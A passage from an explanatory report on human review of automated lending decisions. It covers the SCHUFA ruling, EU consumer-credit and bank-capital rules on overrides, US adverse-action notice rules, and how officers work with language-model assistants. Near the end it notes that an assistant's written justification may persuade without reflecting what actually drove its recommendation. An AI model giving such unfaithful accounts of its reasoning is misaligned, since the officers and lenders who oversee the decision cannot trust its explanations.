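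In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues conclude that a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation.

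An officer's signature is therefore not enough to show that the officer made the decision. A lender could point to officers' initial views, the information they gathered and the cases in which they changed the outcome. The Court did not set a minimum override rate, and it would make little sense to encourage bad overrides just to prove that officers are independent.

Kalus (2025), in *AI systems and a risk of discrimination in creditworthiness assessments*, also discusses the right to human intervention in the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Consumers whose assessment involves automated processing can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. Member states were due to apply these rules from November 20, 2026. A lender that automates small loans will need people who can carry out these reviews and reach a different conclusion from the algorithm.

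### Records of overrides and reasons for refusal

Some banks already have to keep much of the record described above. Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own models to calculate their capital needs must document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who approves it. They must also record each override and analyse how the affected loans perform, both overall and for each person responsible. The rule covers risk ratings, not the decision to lend, but many banks could use the same records for both. Each person will make few overrides, so the individual results will be imprecise.

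Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer application must give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that combines a score with human judgement must take the reasons it gives for a refusal from the part of the assessment that led to it. If the algorithm recommends approval and the officer refuses because the applicant's main customer has gone bankrupt, the letter cannot just list the lowest-scoring items from the model. The lender needs the officer's actual reason, so it needs a written record of each refusal for legal purposes as well as for measuring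 overrides.

### Language-model assistants

The officers in the lending experiments saw scores, limits or charts from prediction models. A language-model assistant could also summarise bank statements, compare an applicant's explanation with the documents, and argue for or against a loan.

To improve on such an assistant's decisions with overrides, officers still need information that it lacks, and the lender still needs to know how often their overrides are right. But the assistant may supply some of the information that officers contributed in the older studies. If it can use a call transcript showing that the late payments date from a hospital stay, that fact is no longer private to the officer. Results such as the lower default rate in Lu and Zhang's experiment may therefore overstate what officers would add today.

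Explanations could change even more, because a Shapley chart is calculated from the model's own predictions, whereas an assistant's written justification may be persuasive without reflecting what determined the recommendation. Findings about charts are therefore a poor guide to how officers will respond to an assistant.

A lender can test this by randomly assigning applications to officers who see only the risk score or to officers who also have the assistant. It should record the officers' first views in both groups and compare profit per application and override accuracy. In the EU, it should also expect the law to treat the two tools together, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. An assistant that prepares files for a credit decision could therefore be part of a high-risk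 system even if it never calculates a score.
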